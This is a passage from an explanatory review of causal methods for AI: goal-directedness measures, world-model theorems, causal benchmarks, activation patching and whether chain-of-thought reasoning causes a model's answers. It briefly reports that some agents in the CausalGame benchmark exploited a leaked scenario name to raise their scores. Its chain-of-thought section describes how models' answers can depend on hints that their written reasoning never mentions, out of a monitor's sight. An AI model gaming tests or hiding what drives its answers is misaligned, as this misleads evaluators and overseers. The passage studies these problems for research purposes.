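- For a mouse that goes right 80% of the time, the best fit is β ≈ 3.5, and the score is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28.
- A mouse that always goes right scores 1, the maximum for one choice between two options.

If utility is constant, all options are equally good, so π_β is completely random for every β. The score is then 0, which rules out constant utility as a rival explanation. MacDermott and colleagues can compute the score without an explicit causal model in Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step decision problems in reinforcement learning. They also give an algorithm for cases where the utility function is unknown.

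A high score doesn't show that the agent would adapt. A clockwork mouse that always turned right would also score 1, and so would a mouse that liked the right-hand square and had no interest in cheese. Kenton and colleagues raised a similar objection to an earlier measure, which was based on how much a goal could compress a description of the behaviour and so could count the rock as an agent. The remedy is to move the cheese and measure again, which combines the score with their test.

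### Is there a fact about what a system wants?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a measure like MEG only indicates how well a formal model fits a system.

Several of their arguments use variations on the mouse example. If the maze contains no cheese, the mouse's behaviour can't affect whether it finds any, so a mouse that searches every corner scores 0 for goal-directedness, the same as one that wanders at random. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that a system is never goal-directed towards a utility it can't affect, which seems right for a stone but odd for a hungry mouse. An experimenter can avoid this problem by testing the mouse in a maze where its behaviour affects whether it finds cheese, but only if the experimenter has already thought of cheese as a possible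 goal.

A related problem is that an agent may pursue a goal but lack the ability to achieve it. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues tried to separate goal-directedness from ability in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They measured how well a language model performed the separate parts of a task, calculated how well it should do on the whole task if it fully used those abilities, and compared this with its actual performance. For example, if random choices would earn 10 points, full use of the model's abilities should earn 50, and the model earns 40, it has achieved (40 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 75% of the possible improvement over random choices.

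The tasks required gathering information, mental effort and carrying out a plan. Most of the models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not fully use their abilities. A model's score was fairly consistent across tasks, and urging it to try harder in the prompt made only a moderate difference. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this approach could in theory deal with agents that lack the relevant ability. But the approach measures how hard a model pursues a goal it has been given, so it can't be used to discover a goal that nobody gave it. The models are from early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

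Rajcic and Søgaard's strongest objection is that experiments can't fully settle how finely to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Replacing the cheese with other food can separate some of these, but there are always further distinctions to test. Looking inside the system doesn't avoid the problem. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, for example, train a classifier to recognise goal-directedness from a network's internal states, using examples of systems trained with sparse and with dense rewards, but someone still has to decide which examples count as having which goal.

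They also argue that measurement becomes intractable when agents influence one another. Two mice competing for the same cheese have to reason about each other's reasoning. Causal games can represent this, but the computation needed to solve them can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Jørgensen and colleagues could handle 1,000 voters because their voting systems made the equilibria easy to compute or approximate, which is unlikely to be true of a network of language-model agents.

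Kenton and colleagues agree that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the choice of variables, but this doesn't make the answer arbitrary. Once the modeller has chosen the variables and specified how to intervene on them, whether the policy changes when the cheese moves is a matter of fact, and people who disagree about the word "goal" can still agree on the result. The objection is more serious for safety audits, where the worry is that a system has a goal nobody intended. An auditor can test whether a model's behaviour fits each goal on a list, but low scores for all of them wouldn't rule out a goal that is missing from the list.

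## Must a capable agent have learned a causal model?

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that adapts when its actions start to have different effects. To adapt well, such a system seems to need some knowledge of how its environment works. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this claim in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They show that an agent that makes good decisions across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it.

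### What the theorem assumes

The setting is a causal influence diagram (CID) with one decision and one utility. An agent's *regret* is the expected utility it loses by not following the optimal policy. The changes are *local interventions* and mixtures of them. A local intervention alters a variable without reference to any other variable, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant to it. A mixture applies each of several local interventions with a given probability. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't practise in the changed environment.

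Suppose the agent's regret is at most δ after every such change. Its decisions then determine, approximately, the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables upstream of the utility. The errors vanish when δ is 0 and grow in proportion to δ while it is small. The proof needs four more conditions:

- The decision affects the utility only directly, not by changing the environment. This covers prediction and classification but excludes most robots and game players.
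- The best decision depends on how likely the environment's states are. Otherwise one fixed decision would always be best, and the agent would need to know nothing.
- The model includes all common causes of its variables, although the agent need not observe them.
- The probabilities are not finely tuned. If X changed only the spread of Y, and the expected utility depended only on Y's average, no decision would reveal X's effect.

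*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment.

### Finding a probability from a switch

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose a program predicts whether the soil in a greenhouse is dry, scoring 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A heater may affect the soil. The program's input doesn't include the state of the heater or the soil, but it does include any changes people make to them. We want to find p, the probability that the soil is dry if someone turns the heater on.

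1. Tell the program that the heater is on and that, with probability 1 − q, someone has also soaked the soil. The soil is now dry with probability q × p.
2. Vary q. A program that predicts optimally answers "dry" when q × p is above 0.5 and "wet" when it is below.
3. If the answer switches at q = 0.625, then p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

We can do the same with the heater off, this time mixing in a change that dries the soil out. If the answer switches at q ≈ 0.714, the soil is dry with probability 0.3 when the heater is off, so the heater affects the soil. If the same method gives a probability of 0.55 when nobody touches the heater, the heater must normally be on half the time, because 0.55 is halfway between 0.3 and 0.8. We have recovered the whole model from the program's answers, without looking at the heater or the soil.

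The switching point is less precise for an imperfect program. If its regret can be as high as 0.1, it may answer either way when the chance of dry soil is between 0.45 and 0.55. The switch could then occur anywhere from q = 0.5625 to q = 0.6875, so the estimate of p could fall anywhere from 0.73 to 0.89. An arrow with a weak effect could go undetected.

The theorem's premise is demanding because it requires the agent to make good decisions after every change, even changes to variables it can't see. Surprisingly, good decisions about a single objective are enough to determine the causal model of everything upstream of it. But "learned a causal model" means only that the policy contains the same information as one, so a giant table listing the best decision for every possible change would qualify.

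Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies. Together, the two results imply that if the training data fit both X → Y and Y → X, no training method can guarantee good decisions after every change, because that would require knowing which variable causes the other.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

In a second theorem, the environment stays fixed and the goal varies. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other. The agent sees the current state, and its action determines the probabilities of the next one. These *transition probabilities* don't change over time. A *world model* in this paper is an approximation of them.

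A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then reach the charger", or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth* is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate δ for goals up to depth n if its chance of achieving each one is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

To extract the model, we offer the agent bets. The mouse on ice goes the way it chose with probability 0.75. We ask it to try going right 20 times, returning to the start after each attempt. Its first move, made before the attempts, commits it to betting that it will end up on the right either at most r times or more than r times. With r = 14, "more" is the better bet, with a probability of 0.62. With r = 15, "at most" is better, with a probability of 0.59. A perfect mouse switches at r = 15, and 15/20 = 0.75, the probability that it goes the way it chose.

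The bets of a much less competent mouse reveal nearly as much. If its failure rate is 0.5, it must still bet on "more" at r = 13 and "at most" at r = 16, because in both cases the wrong bet is less than half as likely to succeed as the right one.

In general, the error in an estimated transition probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.75, this gives:

| Goal depth | Failure rate | Largest possible error |
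|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 41 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 401 | 0.5 | 0.04 |

Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate world model if it has a reasonable chance of completing very long tasks. The exception is rare events, since an agent can be competent without knowing how likely a rare accident is. For an event with probability 0.001, a perfect agent at depth 41 could have an error of 0.007, seven times the probability itself. The theorem also excludes agents that care only about the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind need not have learned the transition probabilities, because it only has to know which action is best.

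The method was tested in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every trained agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and their average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This result is encouraging, but the environment was very small.

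Later proofs relax other assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that even an agent that acts at random must learn its environment, provided that its failure rate is below 0.5. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only a low average regret over a set of bets. If two bets would succeed with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, each wrong choice falls short of the best possible success rate by two thirds, so an agent with an average regret of 0.1 on such bets can choose wrongly at most 15% of the time. Nayebi also proves that when the agent can't see the whole state, its memory must distinguish histories that call for different bets.

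### Where a world model falls short of a causal model

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. Even a world model in the strict sense, a set of transition probabilities, can lack causal information that the 2024 theorem requires.

Suppose a robot works in a greenhouse, and each hour's state records whether the heater is on and whether the soil is dry. The transition probabilities tell the robot how likely each combination is in the next hour, given what it does now, which is enough to plan for any goal. But if one affects the other within the hour, the same probabilities are almost always consistent with either the heater drying the soil or dry soil triggering the heater. The robot would need to know which is true to predict how the soil would change if a technician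 disconnected the heater. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

A world model contains some causal knowledge. If choosing an action counts as an intervention, the model's transition probabilities give the effects of the robot's own actions.

### From the theorems to real systems

These results could help with redesigns such as giving a recommender a path-specific objective, which requires a model of how posts change opinions. If a capable recommender must have learned such a model, its designers might be able to extract it, but Carey doubts that they can count on this.

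Real systems can't respond well to every possible change, so the 2024 theorem doesn't apply to them. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to still reveal part of the causal model, but they don't prove it. The 2025 experiments and Nayebi's theorem show that good average performance can be enough, though only for transition probabilities.

**The knowledge may be inaccessible.** It may be spread across millions of a network's weights. Both extraction methods avoid this problem because they use only the agent's decisions, but they need a great many of them. According to Nayebi, the 2025 proof uses a number of goals proportional to the product of the depth, the number of actions and the square of the number of states. For 20 states, 5 actions and a depth of 50, that is on the order of 100,000 goals. A recommender with millions of users has far too many states for this,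 so designers would need a coarser description of the environment or a way to read the model from the network itself.

**The theorem covers interventions but not counterfactuals.** Carey is right about this limit, and Nayebi proves the corresponding one for world models. Even exact transition probabilities don't determine whether a mouse that slipped while going right would also have slipped while going left. The exception is a deterministic environment, where the transition function gives the outcome of every action. The missing counterfactuals matter more for measuring the strength of an incentive than for using the causal graph to rule one out.

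### How current language models do

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested whether 30 language models could discover causes by experiment. Each model designs a drone by assigning defence values to seven components, and a hidden structural causal model (SCM) determines which drones survive. The language model can send out 200 drones in up to ten batches before submitting a final design, which the researchers test on 1,000 drones. It also writes a report explaining the design.

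The 14 scenarios contain misleading evidence. In one family, a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone, so the right choice is to leave the antenna weak. But the model can inspect only the drones that return, and many of these have damaged antennas, which could lead it to strengthen the antenna by mistake. In the other family, electromagnetic interference destroys drones and also determines their altitude, which makes altitude look like the cause of the losses.

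| Method | Average survival |
|---|---|
| Best possible design | 78–85%, depending on the scenario |
| Best language model (Claude Opus 4.5) | 68.0% |
| Random experiments, analysed by a language model | 57.5% |
| Random design | 52.0% |
| Original design | 49.0% |

Only 5–7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning in the report. Extra reasoning made no consistent difference. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 66.8% at its standard setting and 65.4% at its highest. Removing the selection bias in the drones the models could see raised survival from 63.8% to 72.5%, so that bias accounts for much of the shortfall. Some agents found the scenario's name in the game's software, which raised survival by an average of 18.5 percentage points until Chen and colleagues closed the leak.

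The gap between the models and the best design somewhat overstates their failure, because the researchers derived that design from equations that no player sees. If a player sends batches of 20 drones and 70% survive, the sampling error in each batch's survival rate is about 10 percentage points, so even an excellent experimenter could miss the optimum. The reports are stronger evidence, because a player can explain a mechanism without finding the best numbers. However, the automated judges agreed only moderately on the causal reasoning scores.

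Models do better when the question supplies the causal structure. CLadder questions describe a small causal system in words, give some probabilities and ask for a conclusion, such as the effect of a treatment. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 answered 81.4% of newly generated CLadder questions correctly, and GPT-3.5-turbo 55.5%. GPT-5.5's accuracy ranged from 57% to 97% across types of question. Applying causal rules to a stated graph therefore seems easier for these models than working out the graph. Stronger models have been released since both tests.

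None of this contradicts the theorems, which apply to agents that perform well across many changes or goals. A model that falls for the antenna trap has not met that condition in the drone game.

### How much do passive data leave out?

The causal hierarchy theorem shows that observations alone rarely determine the effects of interventions. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures the missing information as the number of extra bits a computer program would need, given the observational distribution, to state the effects of every intervention on a single variable.

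One of the paper's constructions works like a panel of lights. A fair coin flip determines whether the master light is on. Ten A-lights copy the master light. Each of ten B-lights comes on if the master light and all the A-lights wired to it are on. An observer sees all 21 lights on or all 21 off, whatever the wiring. But if someone forces one A-light off, the B-lights wired to it stay off, while the other B-lights still come on half the time.

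There are 10 × 10 = 100 possible wires, each present or absent, so 2¹⁰⁰ different panels produce the same observations. For most panels, stating the effects of interventions takes about 100 extra bits, and in general the number of extra bits grows with the square of the number of lights. If the wiring is random, a learner that only watches has at most a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of working out all these effects, however long it watches. It can learn them all from ten experiments, each forcing one A-light off.

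This is a worst case that depends on the lights always matching. The extra information shrinks to a constant, regardless of the system's size, if every combination of values is possible, the variables' exogenous causes are independent, and the learner knows the graph. Emadi takes the result as one reason that learning to predict observations need not produce competence with interventions.

### Does text about experiments fill the gap?

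Language models learn by predicting text, and much of that text reports interventions. A sentence such as "when we forced the third A-light off, the first and seventh B-lights stayed off" gives the result of an experiment, which a reader can learn from without performing it. Ten accurate reports of this kind would supply all the missing bits about the panel. The hierarchy theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns data from a system that nobody has disturbed.

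Text can therefore supply information about the effects of interventions that passive data lack, but only when someone has performed and described the intervention, or when its effects can be derived from those of other interventions using known causal assumptions. Text also contains many correlations that writers have mistaken for causal effects, and a model has to distinguish these from experimental results. For a new system, such as a drone with hidden equations, there are no reports to read. Textbooks often give general advice about biased samples, but the models in *CausalGame* mostly failed to apply it.

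Neither benchmark isolates what text contributes, because CLadder states the causal structure and the drone game hides it. A better test would give a model invented reports of experiments on an invented system, mix in misleading correlations, and ask about interventions that no report describes.

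## What do interventions inside a neural network show?

A neural network is a deterministic SCM with known equations. Its exogenous variables are the input and any random numbers used to choose the words it produces. An experimenter can observe every variable in the network, even if its meaning is obscure. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that the usual difficulties of causal inference, which come from unobserved variables, therefore don't arise.

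An experimenter can also run a network on the same input with and without an intervention, whereas a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) note in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that a language model can produce an output for the same sentence under any intervention. Two runs therefore give both potential outcomes, Y_0 and Y_1, for a single unit, and nested counterfactuals need no cross-world assumption.

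The values inside a network are hard to interpret. Suppose we set the 300th number in layer 15 to 0.7. We can calculate exactly how the output changes, but we may not know whether we have changed the representation of a city, a verb tense or an unnamed mixture. As with the diets that raised total cholesterol, someone has to decide which variable the action sets.

### Patching one value

*Activation patching* replaces an internal value during a run, usually with its value from another run. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used a version called *causal tracing* to find where a language model recalls facts such as "The Space Needle is in Seattle".

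A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. In each layer it computes a list of numbers, the *hidden state*, for every token. *Attention heads* bring in information from earlier tokens, and *feed-forward modules* process each token separately. Causal tracing uses three runs:

1. **Clean run.** Give the model "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all the hidden states.
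2. **Corrupted run.** Add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so that the model loses information about the subject.
3. **Patched run.** Repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite one hidden state with its value from the clean run. Let the model compute everything after that as usual.

If x is the clean input, x* the corrupted one and H the chosen hidden state, the effect of the patch is

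P(Seattle | x*, H set to H_x) − P(Seattle | x*).

This is a natural indirect effect, with the hidden state as the intermediate variable. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring one hidden state raised the probability in the corrupted run to 0.301, the indirect effect of that state would be 0.300, or about a third of the total.

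### From gender bias to editing facts

Vig and colleagues introduced this kind of analysis to study gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%. To find the components responsible, they ran the model on the original sentence but set chosen components to their values from the altered one.

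The effects were concentrated in a small part of the network. In a related test with sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", patching 10 of the 144 attention heads in the smallest standard GPT-2 had as much effect as patching all of them. A version of the model with random weights showed almost no bias, so the bias came from training.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Corrupting the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the output of the feed-forward modules at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers store facts about a subject.

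They tested this by changing the weights of one such module with a method called ROME, which makes the smallest adjustment that links the subject to a new answer, for example linking the Space Needle to Paris. In a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stores the fact.

Hase and colleagues checked whether facts are easiest to edit where tracing locates them. They traced 652 facts in the larger model GPT-J and edited each one in several layers. In the layer that ROME normally edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

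The result may arise because tracing replaces a variable's value in one run, while an edit replaces a mechanism in every run. An edit in layer 6 can override a fact that the model would otherwise retrieve in layer 18. Hase and colleagues also tried an editing task closer to tracing, in which the edit had to restore the right answer for a corrupted subject. Tracing did predict success on this task, but only weakly, and the choice of layer still mattered far more. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited component stored the fact.

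It is also unclear how much a successful edit changes. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that ROME edits did much worse on tests with reversed statements and synonyms. A model edited to complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" may still complete related sentences as it did before. The paper also reports that many facts lacked the tracing pattern that Meng and colleagues had found on average.

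### Testing a whole algorithm

Patching can show that a component matters without showing what it does. Geiger and colleagues (2021) propose a stricter test, which starts from a guess about the algorithm the network uses. Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and we think it first computes x + y at some location L and then adds z. An *interchange intervention* tests this with two inputs, a base and a source.

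- With the base (1, 2, 3), the network's output is 6.
- With the source (4, 5, 6), the hypothesis implies that L contains 4 + 5 = 9.
- If we run the base again with L's value copied from the source, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.

If the network gives the predicted answer for every pair of inputs, and a similar test succeeds for z, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps in which the two give the same answer. A *probe*, a classifier trained to read information from hidden states, provides weaker evidence because it can find information that the network never uses.

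The hard part is to find the right location. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂". It has two hidden values,

- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | Answer |
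|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |

Suppose we guess that h₁ stores x₁ and h₂ stores x₂. We take (0, 1) as the base and copy h₁ from the source (1, 1). The algorithm then has two true inputs and outputs "true", but the network computes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and outputs "false". This is the only mismatch among the 16 possible pairs of base and source, so the guess scores 15/16, or 94%, for h₁.

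The guess is wrong because each hidden value mixes both inputs. We can separate them by rotating the axes by 20 degrees:

- y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = x₁
- y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = x₂

If we swap y₁ instead of h₁ and then rotate back, the network's output matches the algorithm's in all 16 cases. The network represents the algorithm's variables, but along directions that don't coincide with single neurons.

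*Distributed alignment search* looks for such directions automatically. It keeps the network's weights fixed and gradually adjusts a rotation to increase the share of swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to learn how many dimensions each variable occupies and applies it to the language model Alpaca. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the general theory, which also covers swaps that use the results of earlier swaps.

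Geiger's group tested the search on a network trained to output "true" when two pairs of objects both match, as in (A, A, B, B), or both differ, as in (A, B, C, D). They tested the hypothesis that the network checks each pair for equality and then compares the results. In the first layer, the best rotation reached 100% accuracy, compared with 60% for a search over groups of neurons. Accuracy was about 50%, which is chance, for a rival hypothesis that the layer passes on the identity of the first object. However, the researchers measured these accuracies on the same examples they used to fit the rotations.

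### Backups and unnatural values

Patching one component at a time can miss a component that has a backup, just as the but-for test missed Suzy's throw because Billy's rock would have hit the bottle instead. If we switch off the main component in a clean run, the backup takes over and the answer stays the same. We can reveal the main component's role by also keeping the backup off, as Halpern's definition of causation allows. Or we can start with a corrupted run and restore the main component, which brings back the right answer. Causal tracing does this, but it can miss two components that an answer needs together, because restoring either one alone has no effect.

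This matters more in some cases than in others. Vig and colleagues patched all attention heads at once and compared the effect with the sum of the effects of patching each head separately. The two differed by 0.7% to 11.3%, so the heads worked mostly independently in their tests.

A patch can also put a network into a state that no input produces. The failed swap in the "and" network did this by combining h₁ = 0.60 with h₂ = 0.94, a pair that appears nowhere in the table. The conclusion drawn from it was still correct, since h₁ does mix both inputs, but in a large network an unnatural state might trigger behaviour that never occurs in normal use. Copying values from a real run is safer than adding noise or setting them to zero, but it can still produce an unnatural combination, as it did in this swap, where both values came from real runs.

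*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes alignment search as setting aside a part of the hidden state that has no effect on behaviour. Unnatural values in that part should be harmless, but in other parts an experimenter needs to check whether the patched states resemble ordinary ones.

Researchers can also check a patch by building it from a theory of what it contains. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tests the idea that hidden states record which item fills which role in a sentence. The researchers built hidden states from this theory and patched them into OLMo-2-13B, an open language model with 13 billion weights. The results nearly matched those of ordinary patching across layers and 14 token positions. This is good evidence that the theory captures what made the ordinary patches work, at least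 for those prompts.

### Different explanations with the same score

Suppose the network that adds three numbers stores x, y and z in separate places and adds them all at the end. We can treat the places for x and y together as the location of x + y. Copying both from (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which fits the hypothesis that the network adds x and y first. But we can also treat the places for y and z as the location of y + z. Copying those gives 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, which fits the hypothesis that the network adds y and z first. Both hypotheses pass every test, although the network computes neither sum as a separate step.

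Geiger's group had a similar result in their second experiment, where they trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "sitars" and "instruments". A search found a variable for whether the first word implies the second, with 100% accuracy. A further search split that variable into separate representations of the two words, with up to 98% accuracy, so the network was storing the two words rather than a judgement about them. In the equality task, the same check found no such split, which supports the claim that the first layer represents equality.

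*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) finds that many algorithms can fit the same network. Each correctly predicts the results of swaps on the tested inputs, but their predictions can differ on other inputs. The choice of algorithm therefore matters when someone wants to know how the network will behave on untested inputs.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

A rotation is a simple kind of map, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows more complicated ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs it, as long as swaps copy values from real runs. The theorem assumes that

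- one could list all the possible inputs, as one can for text;
- the hidden states in every layer still identify the input;
- every layer has some hidden state that leads to each possible answer;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

The proof works because a flexible enough map can identify the input from the hidden state and compute the algorithm's variables from that input. After a swap, it can output a hidden state that makes the network give the algorithm's answer, so the map computes the algorithm instead of the network. Similarly, the defender of the total-cholesterol model could protect it from refutation by choosing what counted as an intervention.

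Sutter and colleagues showed that the problem also arises in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm first checks the order in which the names appear. With a complicated map, accuracy was 100% even for language models with random weights, which can't do the task. With a rotation, accuracy came close to 100% only for the fully trained model, and it rose during training roughly as the model's performance on the task did.

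One defence is to allow only rotations and similar linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a large pretrained language model, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do have them. This supports the restriction, but researchers who search mainly with linear maps are unlikely to find non-linear representations.

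Another defence is to test the map on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested with different names from those used in training, the complicated map failed, which suggests that it had memorised facts about particular names. A random network is also a useful control, because a high score is informative only if the same kind of map scores much lower on a network that can't do the task. Geiger's group had already found that even rotations could raise the accuracy on random networks if the hidden layer was much larger than the input.

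### How well do the methods score?

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compare methods on shared tasks and four language models with up to 8 billion weights. One part of the benchmark concerns *circuits*, small sets of components and connections that are supposed to perform a task by themselves. To test a circuit C, the benchmark gives everything outside it values from a different input. It then calculates

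faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m measures the preference for the right answer, N is the whole network and ∅ is a circuit with nothing in it. A circuit that behaves like the whole network has a faithfulness of 1. Each method's score is the average distance from 1 over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is best.

On sentences like the one about Juana, randomly chosen circuits scored about 0.7, and the best methods scored 0.01 to 0.03. On harder school science questions, the best score was 0.18. Patching every connection separately scored 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5. A fast approximation of this method scored 0.02 on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples for the slower method, and also that the effects of single connections may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

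The other part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find a particular variable, such as the carried digit in addition. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so we carry 1. If we replace this carry with the one from 30 + 47, which is 0, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later entries. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy for Llama-3.1 8B in each method's best layer. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separately trained network that re-expresses a hidden state as many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

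| Variable | Selected neurons | Sparse autoencoder | Alignment search | Best 2025 entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 73% | 65% | 91% | 94% |
| A city's continent | 80% | 72% | 83% | 89% |
| A city's country | 59% | 57% | 64% | 79% |
| Carried digit | 58% | 55% | 65% | 65% |

Alignment search has an advantage because it learns from the hypothesised algorithm, while a sparse autoencoder finds features without it. Even so, the autoencoder's features were no better than ordinary neurons. The low scores for the carried digit may mean that the model doesn't add by carrying, or that it represents the carry in a way these methods can't find.

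The two best 2025 entries added non-linear steps to alignment search. Arad and colleagues caution that such methods can find features the model doesn't contain, and call for more controls. The simpler entry did about as well as the more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) applies patching to larger models to find the point at which they settle on a rhyme when writing a couplet. The experimenters copied a hidden state from a run whose first line had a different ending, and checked whether the second line now rhymed with that ending. In Gemma-3-27B, patching worked at the last word of the first line in earlier layers, but at the line break from about layer 30, so the information had moved there before the second line began. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had no such effect, and the models kept using the last word throughout. Adding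 a fixed vector to the hidden state, a different kind of intervention, gave the same result as patching in each of the three models. The difference between models is therefore less likely to be an artefact of patching, though patches at single positions could miss a plan spread over several.

### Does written reasoning cause the answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer. People who monitor a model by reading this text need to know whether the answer depends on it. We can treat the text as an intermediate variable in a causal graph with two paths from question to answer, question → reasoning → answer and question → answer.

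Suppose a question comes with a hint that the answer is B, and we measure how often the model answers B:

| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Question without the hint | 20% | 35% |
| Question with the hint | 60% | 70% |

The hint raises the share of B answers from 20% to 70%. The natural indirect effect, through the text, is 35 − 20 = 15 points. The natural direct effect is 60 − 20 = 40 points. Most of the hint's influence would bypass the written reasoning, so someone who read only the text could miss it. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) notes that in some real experiments with hints, models trained to reason mentioned the hints that influenced them more often than other models did, but far from always.

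*Correlation or Causation* (2025) intervenes on the instruction, the written reasoning and, for models that have one, a separate stage of long exploratory thinking. It then classifies models by which of these affect the answer. If a model's answer depends on the instruction but not on the written reasoning, that reasoning plays no part in producing the answer.

Deleting a model's reasoning is a poor test of how much the content matters, because it also removes the format the model expects and the extra computation it does while writing. *Why2Speak* (2026) separates content from format in a model that decides whether to intervene in a situation or stay silent. With no reasoning, the model intervened almost every time. Compared with neutral filler text, the first half of its real reasoning moved its decisions modestly closer to those it made with its full reasoning. Deleting the reasoning had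 therefore exaggerated the importance of the content.

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent* argues that hidden states, more than the written text, carry the reasoning. It sets out what evidence would show the opposite:

- Changing a relevant step in the text should systematically change the answer.
- Giving the model the same amount of extra computation, without the meaningful text, should not have the same effect.
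- The model should commit to an answer as the text develops, rather than earlier in its hidden states.

*Why2Speak* meets only part of this demanding standard. Its filler control shows that the content matters, but not that the model reaches its decision through the text.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports interventions on a model's hidden features, both when it answered directly and when it reasoned in writing. Removing features that were active in both cases had a similarly large effect on the answer in each. Features that were active only during written reasoning made no additional difference. The model therefore seems to rely on much the same internal features with and without written reasoning. The written reasoning could still matter, because reading it could change how active those features are.

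Some models do their intermediate reasoning in hidden states instead of text. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) treats each hidden step as a variable in an SCM and overwrites it to find out which steps the answer depends on and when the model commits to one answer. Because there is no text to edit, experimenters again have to work out what the hidden values mean.
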